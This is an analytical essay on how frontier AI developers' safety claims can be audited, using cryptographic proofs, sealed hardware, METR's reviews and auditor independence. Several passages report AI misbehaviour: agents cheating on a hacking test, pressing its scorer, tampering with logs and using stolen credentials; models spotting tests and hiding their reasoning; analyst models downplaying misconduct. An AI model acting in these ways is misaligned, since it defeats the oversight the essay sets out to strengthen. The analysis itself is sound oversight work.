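*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into two stages. In the first, the developer commits to its training data, takes the order of the examples from a public source of random numbers, and proves every training step, including the model's calculation, the correction derived from its error and the resulting change to the weights. The developer then publishes a hash of the final weights. In the second, an auditor can ask a question about the hidden data or weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Larkfield's auditor, for example, might ask whether any training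 example closely resembles one of the 100 tasks.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced one such audit, a search of 1,020 photographs for copyrighted images, at $108. Training a film recommender twice and comparing the results would have cost $8,456. Their models were small image classifiers and recommenders, and they estimated the costs of complete training runs instead of producing every proof. The method reveals the model's architecture. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, since a proof that Larkfield trained on certain examples doesn't show that the examples were harmless.

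*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the operations it covers, proving a challenge of 512 tokens took 131 seconds on the largest model, and checking the proof took less than half a second. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to prove training on a trillion tokens, so an auditor could check only a sample of the steps in a large run. If Larkfield used 100 of a million steps to teach the model to fail, a random sample of 1,000 steps would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

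### Running the test inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the environment's memory and prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. The chip also hashes the software inside and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone who knows the hash of the agreed test program can use the attestation to confirm that the program ran unaltered.

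Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use hardware attestation for audits in which the developer won't show its model and the auditor won't show the questions. Both parties verify the machine's attestation, then send it their material in encrypted form. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log. The researchers tried this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to fit into memory.

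The sealed test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. Using a general-purpose processor instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and sealing multiplied it by another 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with their own sealed mode could reduce the cost to about five times that of the ordinary GPU, but they didn't test any. The sealed test would also be slower. If each of Larkfield's 100 tasks took a million tokens, one sealed machine would need more than 20 months, compared with six days for the GPU.

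Compression also lowered the score. The sealed model got 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though part of that gap came from a difference in context size. The gap is wider than the one between Larkfield's 45 tasks and its cut-off of 50, so if Larkfield had to compress its model for the test, the compressed copy could pass even though the full model would fail.

For a hacking test, sealed hardware has an important advantage over proofs of inference. The agreed program can include the simulated network and the scoring, so Larkfield can't feed the model false replies.

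However, the arrangement depends on the chip's maker. Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge an attestation. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype the maker is Amazon, which is also one of the twelve developers with a safety framework, so an audit of Amazon's models on this hardware would depend on Amazon's signature. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed hardware, for example by observing side effects of a calculation or by interfering with memory. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, protection against skilled attackers with physical access is typically limited. This matters in an audit because the developer often owns the building that houses the hardware. Enclosures that prevent or record tampering could help, but attestation alone would probably not be enough against a government that controls the data centre, according to the same report.

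Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But a flaw in any one machine could expose the model's weights and the test questions.

Current sealed systems are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. At the workshop, a speaker from OpenMined, which develops tools for working with private data, presented ways to audit a model without either side revealing its material. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on sealed machines that are meant to protect weights and users' data rather than certify test results.

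Anthropic has developed FlashProve, which uses proofs to verify AI responses. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a possible way to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Meta's model, not on Claude, and the published code is an unmaintained research prototype. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

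### A complete protocol

If sealed hardware could hold Larkfield's next model at full size, Larkfield and the auditor could combine these methods with the register as follows.

1. Before training begins, Larkfield registers its cut-off and decision rule. The auditor writes 100 private tasks and registers a hash of them.
2. Larkfield and the auditor agree on the test program, which contains the attack tools, the computing budget, the simulated networks, the scoring and the decision rule. They register its hash.
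3. When training ends, Larkfield registers a hash of the weights. It can no longer substitute a weaker model.
4. The sealed machine starts and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs this key together with the program's hash. Larkfield and the auditor check the signature, then send the encrypted weights and tasks.
5. The machine hashes what it has received and stops if anything differs from the register. Otherwise it runs each task once and applies the decision rule.
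6. The chip signs a statement that contains the result, the hashes of the weights, tasks and program, the number of the register entry, and a random number from the auditor. The machine publishes the statement.
7. After release, the machines that serve customers load the weights only if their hash matches the one in the statement. They sign each answer to show that it came from the tested model.

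The auditor's random number prevents Larkfield from presenting an old pass as a new one. Schnabl and colleagues omit this precaution from their simplified description. Publishing only "pass" or "fail" keeps the score private, but readers can't tell a model that solved 5 tasks from one that solved 49. The statement could instead give a range, such as "between 40 and 49", without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

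Larkfield may not want to serve every customer from sealed machines. South and colleagues suggest letting customers or auditors challenge individual answers afterwards. Larkfield would save what it needs for a proof, answer immediately, and produce the proof only on request. If it secretly used another model for 5% of answers, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer it could not prove. The rules would have to count a missing proof as a failed challenge, or Larkfield could avoid failing by claiming it had lost the files.

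*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares the options and recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on hardware and others may need to recheck the evidence later. It recommends sampling for large volumes of answers, and sealed hardware where everyone trusts the hardware's maker. By that reasoning, Larkfield could use sealed hardware for the scored test and occasional proofs for the answers it gives to customers.

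If Larkfield compresses the model to save money, the hash of the weights changes completely, even if the model behaves almost identically. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by compressing the model inside a sealed machine, which then attests that the small version came from the large one. The hash stays the same if Larkfield changes only the filters or standing instructions, so for the safeguard test the signed statement has to include those too.

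### Runs and choices outside the proof

Larkfield could follow the protocol exactly and still mislead people, because the signature covers only the run in the sealed machine. If the machine numbers each run in the register before the first task, and a run without a result counts as a failure, Larkfield can't repeat the sealed test and publish only the result it likes. But it can still test the model as often as it wants on its thousands of ordinary chips. It could score ten versions there and register the one that performs worst on hacking tasks. The auditor's private tasks make such testing less useful but don't prevent it.

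To rule out hidden runs, an auditor would need evidence about every chip Larkfield owns. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions sensors that classify a chip's work from its power consumption, and tests of what a chip's memory contains. The sensors are coarse and noisy, so they would probably miss a test of 400 chip-hours too.

A valid signature can't make up for a badly chosen test either. If all 100 tasks involve one kind of network and the model is much better at attacking another, the sealed machine will certify a low score that is accurate for those tasks but understates what the model can do. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

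Elicitation is harder to combine with sealed testing. Drawing out a model's abilities involves reading its failed attempts, changing the tools and trying again, whereas the sealed program repeats the set-up that Larkfield and the auditor froze beforehand. If that set-up is poor, or the model holds back, the machine will sign a correctly recorded score that understates what the model can do. Larkfield and the auditor should therefore do the elicitation on practice tasks before the sealed test, working in the open, and use the best set-up they find in the sealed program. The machine should also encrypt the full transcripts so that only the auditor can read them. The auditor could then see, for example, if the model stopped after its first error in 30 of the 100 tasks.

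## Who has carried out such reviews, and how independent they were

Even a sealed test needs an auditor to write the private tasks, agree on the program and read the transcripts. Few outsiders have done comparable work inside an AI company, and many of the published examples come from METR. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on the companies it reviews to let it in. Developers also give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for other research as well.

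### The undisclosed thresholds behind gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy to be more dangerous to see what a malicious user could do with the model. It concluded that even this copy did not reach the High threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk. METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined the method.

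The review's scope was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve elicitation or add tests, and that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an older model. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether the release was wise or the thresholds were justified.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight, perhaps because METR considered one only partly addressed. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that could have decided the classification, since an earlier OpenAI model had already passed the expert baseline on the other three tests. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI then reported that an older version of the test had overestimated performance, and that it had fixed the test and rerun every model. The correction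 may have been right, but it lowered scores on the one test that the earlier model had not passed. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI set the cut-off before or after correcting the test.

METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore report OpenAI's claim that it had set its thresholds in advance, but could not confirm it. Registration is also useful only if someone outside the developer has the record. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running evaluations that use them.

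METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. In the passage about threshold criteria, METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's draft paper and the final one, and OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because drafts are confidential. METR says the removal did not affect its conclusions. The differences may have been harmless, but comparing drafts is one of the few ways to find out whether a criterion changed after the results came in, and readers of the review can't do that.

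### Three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has also reviewed three arguments by Anthropic that one of its models posed very little risk of a certain kind. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that the company's deployed models were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote it as practice for possible future obligations under its policy.

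METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report and some of the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Anthropic answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to conceal its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

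METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about whether the model could recognise tests and hide its reasoning.

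An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before publication, which was good for safety, but readers could not see most of what it had originally got wrong. For its 2026 reviews, METR published one version assessing the document Anthropic first sent and another assessing the revision, and it recommends reading the first (METR, 2026).

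The second argument concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR's main objections were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, and had offered little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR wanted more predictions that a test could prove wrong. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other tests.

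The third review came closest to checking a threshold. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level AI researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could give was that the model was unlikely to reach that level within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

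Anthropic contacted only the five employees who had initially given a higher answer, to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that the survey was a main input to the ruling, and its key table asked them about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

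METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating research in the months since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. An auditor who has to give an opinion before release would not have months of public use to draw on. None of METR's listed objections concerns when Anthropic set its decision rule, including whether it had decided beforehand how many of the 16 would have to say yes or how to handle unclear answers.

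### Four companies and one incident

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. The study assessed the companies' exposure to this risk at one point in time, so it didn't test whether any company had followed its own safety framework.

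METR's review had better publication terms than earlier ones, because no company could block the report. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, and could have information about itself redacted or anonymised. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Those omissions may all have been reasonable, but METR alone decided what was relevant.

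The Hugging Face incident led to the most restricted of these investigations. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to examine how its agents had worked together between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in their hacking test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

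Readers on the forum LessWrong noted that OpenAI had planned for the investigators behind *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* to spend two days on site. It invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. According to one reader, the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions, and why the behaviour had arisen was not one of them. Readers also noted that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. The investigators noted that one AI analyst did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious, and that a second then played down the same behaviour.

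One reader argued that the investigation shouldn't be called independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Another thought it far better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points are fair. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. This gives some assurance because they put their names to it, but it can't cover events that OpenAI never let them examine.

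| Review | Time | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Before release, with 14 working days to make changes | Draft paper, data description, older model's transcripts | Approval of the text; one reference removed |
| Anthropic's sabotage pilot | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, sample data, one staff interview | Review before publication; no changes |
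| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto; one passage reworded |
| Research by Opus 4.6 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Veto; no redactions |
| Four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Internal models and raw reasoning | No veto; redaction and silent exit |
| Hugging Face | Six days on site | Agents' transcripts, but not the main model | Redaction |

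Anthropic did not use its veto over either Opus 4.6 review, and METR says it wants future agreements to cover redactions only. But a veto matters even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic had blocked a review, METR could still have told the public that one was under way, because the agreement allowed it. Nobody outside the four-company study would have known if a company had left early.

### The compliance reviews that developers promised

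None of these was a full compliance review. Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that two developers, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews. G42 promised one every year, so at least one should exist by now, and outsiders can reasonably ask G42 who carried it out and what they found.

Anthropic made its promise before version 3.0 replaced most of its policy, so an auditor should first compare the old and new wording. Anthropic has since put more weight on outside reviews of its risk reports. These can go deeper than a check of procedure, as METR's criticism of the survey shows, but they don't test whether Anthropic followed its policy. METR's list of its assessments, which runs to September 2026, includes reviews of Anthropic's arguments and models but no check of its compliance.

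Reviews of risk reports aren't guaranteed either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request one, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), it had not done so for the August 2026 report. A developer's own documents may also include little about what an outsider found. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says METR's testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion about AI research, but METR's list has no separate entry for that model, so a reader can't easily check how strong the agreement was. Outsiders can criticise a ruling without being invited, but they can't inspect the records behind it. One uninvited critique, the *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties.

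### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five working days for testing Astra, but SecureBio received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. A member of the research group Palisade told NPR that evaluators commonly get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

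Embedding evaluators in the company is meant to remove that constraint. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture and promised it access like an employee's. NPR called this the first arrangement of its kind, though METR had taken part in an embedded exercise earlier that year to test how Anthropic monitors its agents. OpenAI's chief executive has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

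Accenture's independence is open to doubt because it also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest, and that Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions. Homewood and colleagues advise developers to choose a reviewer that sells them no other services. Accenture as a whole benefits if companies trust Claude, even if it keeps its evaluators apart from its sales staff.

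A contract for embedded evaluators should also specify whom they report to. If Larkfield's evaluators find a missing test run and their only contact is the head of the cyber test team, nobody else may hear of it. They should be able to report it to the board and to their own organisation without asking permission, and Larkfield should have to give the board a written reason for removing an evaluator. Evaluators who work beside a team for months will also make friends there, which could bias them. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs potential bias against the skills a project requires.

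### Choosing the reviewer

Few reviewers can both check records, as accountants do, and test models, as evaluation organisations do. Homewood and colleagues rate the main candidates on five criteria. One of them worked for METR, an evaluation organisation, which is a possible conflict of interest in their ratings of such organisations.

| Criterion | Big Four accountants | Evaluation organisations | Security audit firms | Consultancies |
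|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of frontier AI | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Risk management | High | Medium | High | High |
| Compliance reviews | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Public reputation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Handling sensitive information | High | Medium | High | High |

On these ratings, a consultancy such as Accenture has no advantage over an accounting firm. But the ratings are broad judgements about types of firm, and a consultancy could hire experienced evaluators. Evaluation organisations also have more relevant experience than they did in 2025, because METR's later reviews involved questioning staff and comparing a company's summary with its evidence.

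Checking the three claims about Larkfield's threshold requires different skills. An accountant would be well suited to dating the register entry, sampling the logs and reconciling the list of runs with the computing records. An evaluation organisation should rerun the hacking tasks and judge whether Larkfield's tools were good enough. A security firm could check that the filters work and that customers receive the model Larkfield tested. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organisation for an ambitious review, and with experts in each field for a comprehensive one.

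Mixed teams cost more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible. If the accountant confirms that a score of 45 matches the logs but the evaluator thinks Larkfield's testers used weak tools, both reports could be correct without establishing whether the model met the threshold. One organisation should therefore sign the overall opinion and say which parts rest on another's work. The evaluator also needs the right to publish its disagreements, especially if it is a subcontractor, because the lead firm could otherwise omit them to keep the client.

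### What internal auditors can add

An outside team that comes once a year will miss most of what happens. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, or roughly three for each annual review. They propose that each developer set up an internal audit unit, as banks and listed companies already have, to check the company's own controls and report directly to the board.

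Internal audit differs from a safety team's review of its colleagues' work because internal auditors report to the board. For the pilot, Anthropic published an internal review alongside METR's, and METR could read the internal review before forming its own view. That was useful, but members of a research team who depend on the same managers as the colleagues they are reviewing don't have an internal auditor's independence.

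Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which includes release decisions and the power to override them. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about its abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways to attack it. Governance changes more slowly, and auditing it takes less specialist knowledge. Checking that Larkfield registered its cut-off before training is mostly a governance audit, so an internal auditor without much knowledge of hacking could do it for every model.

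The unit could also keep the evidence for outsiders. At Larkfield, it could store copies of the test plan and job records as they are made, which would give the test team fewer chances to alter them before the external audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest an internal review before the external one so that the company can fix problems early. That is sensible for ongoing safeguards, but a company can't go back and fix a threshold it set too late. The internal auditor should record what it finds before anyone corrects it, and show the outside auditor that record.

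Developers can staff internal audit themselves, hire an outside firm to do it, or combine the two under a chief audit executive. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination, since employees can handle the most secret material while outside specialists provide expertise and credibility. Internal audit still can't replace an outside review, because the company employs the auditors. Gomez and colleagues also note that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

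### Whether auditors should compete

Evaluators interviewed by NPR described a lopsided relationship with developers. Developers "have all the bargaining power", said Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has proposed a middle option between such a law and today's private contracts.

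Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises Freedman's proposal and then argues against it. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers meet them. A developer that opted in would need a certificate from one of these organisations and would get partial protection from liability in return. Specialists could then establish the facts, and politicians could decide how to respond. Competition between the organisations is supposed to improve the tests, and an organisation that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

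Scholl objects that auditors compete for developers' business, so they will compete to be quick, cheap and lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused a package the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had certified these agencies too, but their penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Buyers of AI may not correct this, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

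A small calculation shows how damaging this choice could be. Suppose Larkfield's filters are inadequate, and each of four licensed auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly approving them. If Larkfield must accept the first auditor's answer, it gets a certificate 20% of the time. If it can try all four, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%,

assuming their mistakes are independent. No auditor has to be corrupt. The four may simply disagree about what "adequate" means, and Larkfield publishes the answer it likes.

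The objection is weaker when the criteria are precise. An auditor has little room to be lenient when checking whether a register entry came before training, but a lot when deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Freedman's market would therefore work better for checking compliance with numerical thresholds than for judging whether a framework is good enough. The government outcome standards he proposes would also have to be measurable, and standards for rare catastrophes usually aren't.

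Larkfield could also register its choice of auditor, just as it registers its tests. If every appointment has a number and a public start date, the company can't dismiss three critical auditors and reveal only the fourth. If an engagement ended early, both sides would have to explain why. Under the same rule, no company could have left METR's four-company study silently, though the rule might also have deterred some from joining.

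Scholl considers assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but he argues that this would also remove the competition that Freedman relies on to improve tests. That objection doesn't seem decisive, because auditors could still compete for research money or to stay in the pool, based on how well their methods find problems planted in practice models. They would then have a reason to do good work without having to please the next client.

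### Paying, rotating and inspecting auditors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower figure would cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a high-assurance audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, although the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would help start it.

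They want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. A fund would address that financial dependence. It would do less for METR, which takes no fees and still softened some of its choices to keep its working relationships. METR needs access from developers, and a fund can't provide that unless contributors also promise to admit whichever assessor it selects, on standard terms. The fund should also pay for tokens, so that an investigator doesn't need $400,000 of credit from the company under investigation.

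Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to rotate after a set period. This limits how familiar reviewers become with their clients, but by Freedman's count the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and fewer could run a review of this depth. A new reviewer would also lack the previous one's knowledge. METR used private information from its sabotage review when it examined Anthropic's claims about automated research two months later, and a new reviewer would have had to ask for that information again. Larkfield could change the person who signs the opinion more often than it changes the organisation, and have the incoming auditor read the outgoing one's files before the handover. A ban on equity in the developer and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs there would preserve more expertise than rotation, but they would also shrink the small pool of candidates.

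Another possibility is a body that inspects the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the United States created one for accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors select completed audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. An AI equivalent could read METR's full notes on the four-company study and decide whether the redactions and omitted claims were irrelevant to the study's conclusions. It could also check whether an auditor had asked for a record of when a developer set a threshold or had relied on the developer's statement alone.

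Inspectors would need access to the same secrets as the auditors, and probably the same scarce skills. They would also need a penalty they were willing to use. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. There are so few AI evaluators that taking away one's licence could leave some developers with nobody to audit them. Publishing each inspection's findings, and having another auditor repeat the defective part of the work, would punish carelessness without closing the firm.

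## What the auditor reports, to whom, and what the law requires

Most people who rely on an audit of Larkfield will never see the company's logs. They will read a page or two from the auditor, or only what the company chooses to repeat. Even a thorough audit can mislead the public if the auditor words the opinion vaguely or if Larkfield can cut the awkward parts before releasing it.

### What an opinion should contain

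An opinion should open with the exact claim the auditor tested, such as "The new model met the cyber release condition in version 2 of Larkfield's framework." This claim covers one promise in one version, so readers are less likely to mistake it for a verdict on the whole company. A broader claim, such as "Larkfield follows its safety framework," covers dozens of promises, and an auditor could confirm most of them without looking at the cyber test.

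The auditor should then list the evidence it saw and the evidence the developer refused. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to create federal oversight of frontier AI, is a useful model. It would require licensed assessors to describe the period they covered, the materials they reviewed, their methods and any material limit on their access, and the lead assessor to certify that the report omits no material information.

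Each finding needs its own assurance level, because the evidence is rarely equally strong for all of them. The list of exceptions should include faults that the developer corrected during the review.

An opinion also needs conditions under which it expires, such as a change to the model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid would have to report this within seven days.

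Auditors of company accounts have four standard verdicts. They give an unqualified opinion if they accept the accounts, a qualified opinion if they accept them except for a particular item, an adverse opinion if they reject them, and a disclaimer if they have too little evidence to give an opinion. Auditors of AI developers need an equivalent of the disclaimer, "could not be determined". Otherwise, whenever evidence is missing, they will have to either pass the developer or accuse it of falling short.

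The auditor should always give the reason for such a finding. If Larkfield withheld its job records, it caused the gap in the evidence and can fix it by releasing them. If 100 tasks were too few to settle the question, the test was too small. Customers and regulators would have much more reason to be suspicious in the first case.

### An opinion on Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield released its model without the extra safeguards because the model scored below the cut-off, and Larkfield refused to show the auditor its job records. A short opinion might read as follows.

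> The auditor examined one claim, that Larkfield's new model met the condition in version 2 of the company's framework for release without extra cyber safeguards. The condition is a success rate below 50% on 100 expert tasks. The auditor read the test plan, the decision papers and the logs of all 100 scored attempts, reran 40 tasks and interviewed six employees. Larkfield refused to provide its job-scheduling records for May, citing commercial secrecy. The auditor established with moderate assurance that the threshold existed. The plan named the tasks, the tools, the cut-off and the officer responsible, but it did not specify whether 50% referred to the score on these tasks or to the model's success rate on tasks of this kind. The auditor also established with moderate assurance that Larkfield set the cut-off before training the model. Larkfield registered it on 14 January, and invoices from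 its data centre show that training began on 2 February. Larkfield already knew, however, that its previous model had solved 44 of the same tasks. The auditor could not determine whether the new model met the condition. In the recorded run, it solved 45 tasks, one fewer than Larkfield reported, and success rates from 36% to 55% are consistent with that score. Without the job records, the auditor also could not establish that this was the only full run. This opinion expires six months after its date, or earlier if Larkfield changes the model's weights or its cyber threshold, or if a new tool raises the model's score on the practice tasks by five or more.

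An overall grade such as "substantially compliant" would hide the most important finding. Larkfield did well on two of the three findings, but not on the one that bears on whether the model is dangerous.

Larkfield could also quote the opinion selectively. It could announce that an independent audit had confirmed its threshold was set in advance and found a score of 45, below the cut-off of 50. Both statements are true, but most readers would conclude that the model had passed. The contract should require Larkfield to give all three findings whenever it mentions the audit, and allow the auditor to correct Larkfield in public.

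Handing over the job records would remove only one of the two doubts. Even if the records showed only one full run, the model's true success rate might still be above 50%.

### Who gets to read the report

Developers and auditors can choose between several disclosure arrangements, or combine them.

| Arrangement | What Larkfield's customers would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement only | That an outside firm reviewed the framework | A failure looks the same as a pass |
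| Public summary | The findings, in a few lines | Whoever writes it can leave things out |
| Redacted report | The findings, the methods and some of the evidence | Redactions can hide failures as well as secrets |
| Full report to the board or a regulator | Nothing directly | The public has to trust the recipients to act |

An acknowledgement has some value if the company would otherwise refuse any review, because the auditor may find problems that the company then fixes. But the company shouldn't be able to cite a review in a release announcement while keeping the result secret.

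The board and the regulator need the full report because they can stop a release or demand changes. They should receive it when the managers whose work it covers do. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time. Larkfield's staff should still be able to correct factual mistakes in a draft, but the auditor should keep the draft and a record of every change.

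The public should get a redacted report with a summary written by the auditor. Most readers will see only the summary, so its author influences public opinion more than anyone who edits the body of the report.

### Who controls the redactions

The auditor should withhold details that are too dangerous to publish. Suppose the auditor finds that Larkfield's filters let through 3% of harmful requests, mostly those that follow a particular template. The auditor should withhold the template, because attackers could use it to get past the filters. But the auditor should publish the 3% figure, because Larkfield promised less than 1% in its framework and customers need to know the actual rate. Attackers would learn from the figure only that an attack is worth trying.

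It may be reasonable to delay publishing even the figure for a short time if Larkfield can repair the filters quickly. The regulator could receive it immediately and the public within 30 days, even if the repair was unfinished, because an open-ended delay would reward Larkfield for working slowly.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for hiding results. A rival might learn something from Larkfield's attack software or computing budget, but almost nothing from the fact that its model solved 45 tasks or that the company refused to show its job records.

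Larkfield knows best which details would help attackers or competitors, but it also has the strongest motive to hide a failure. It should therefore propose redactions with a reason for each, and the auditor should accept or dispute them. A regulator with access to the full text should settle any dispute, because the auditor may underestimate a security risk and may want to keep Larkfield as a client.

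The FRONTIER Act includes part of this arrangement. The developer would redact the public version of an assessment and explain each redaction. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they considered too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report in private. The bill doesn't give the assessor the right to request a review, although it would be the first to notice a misleading redaction.

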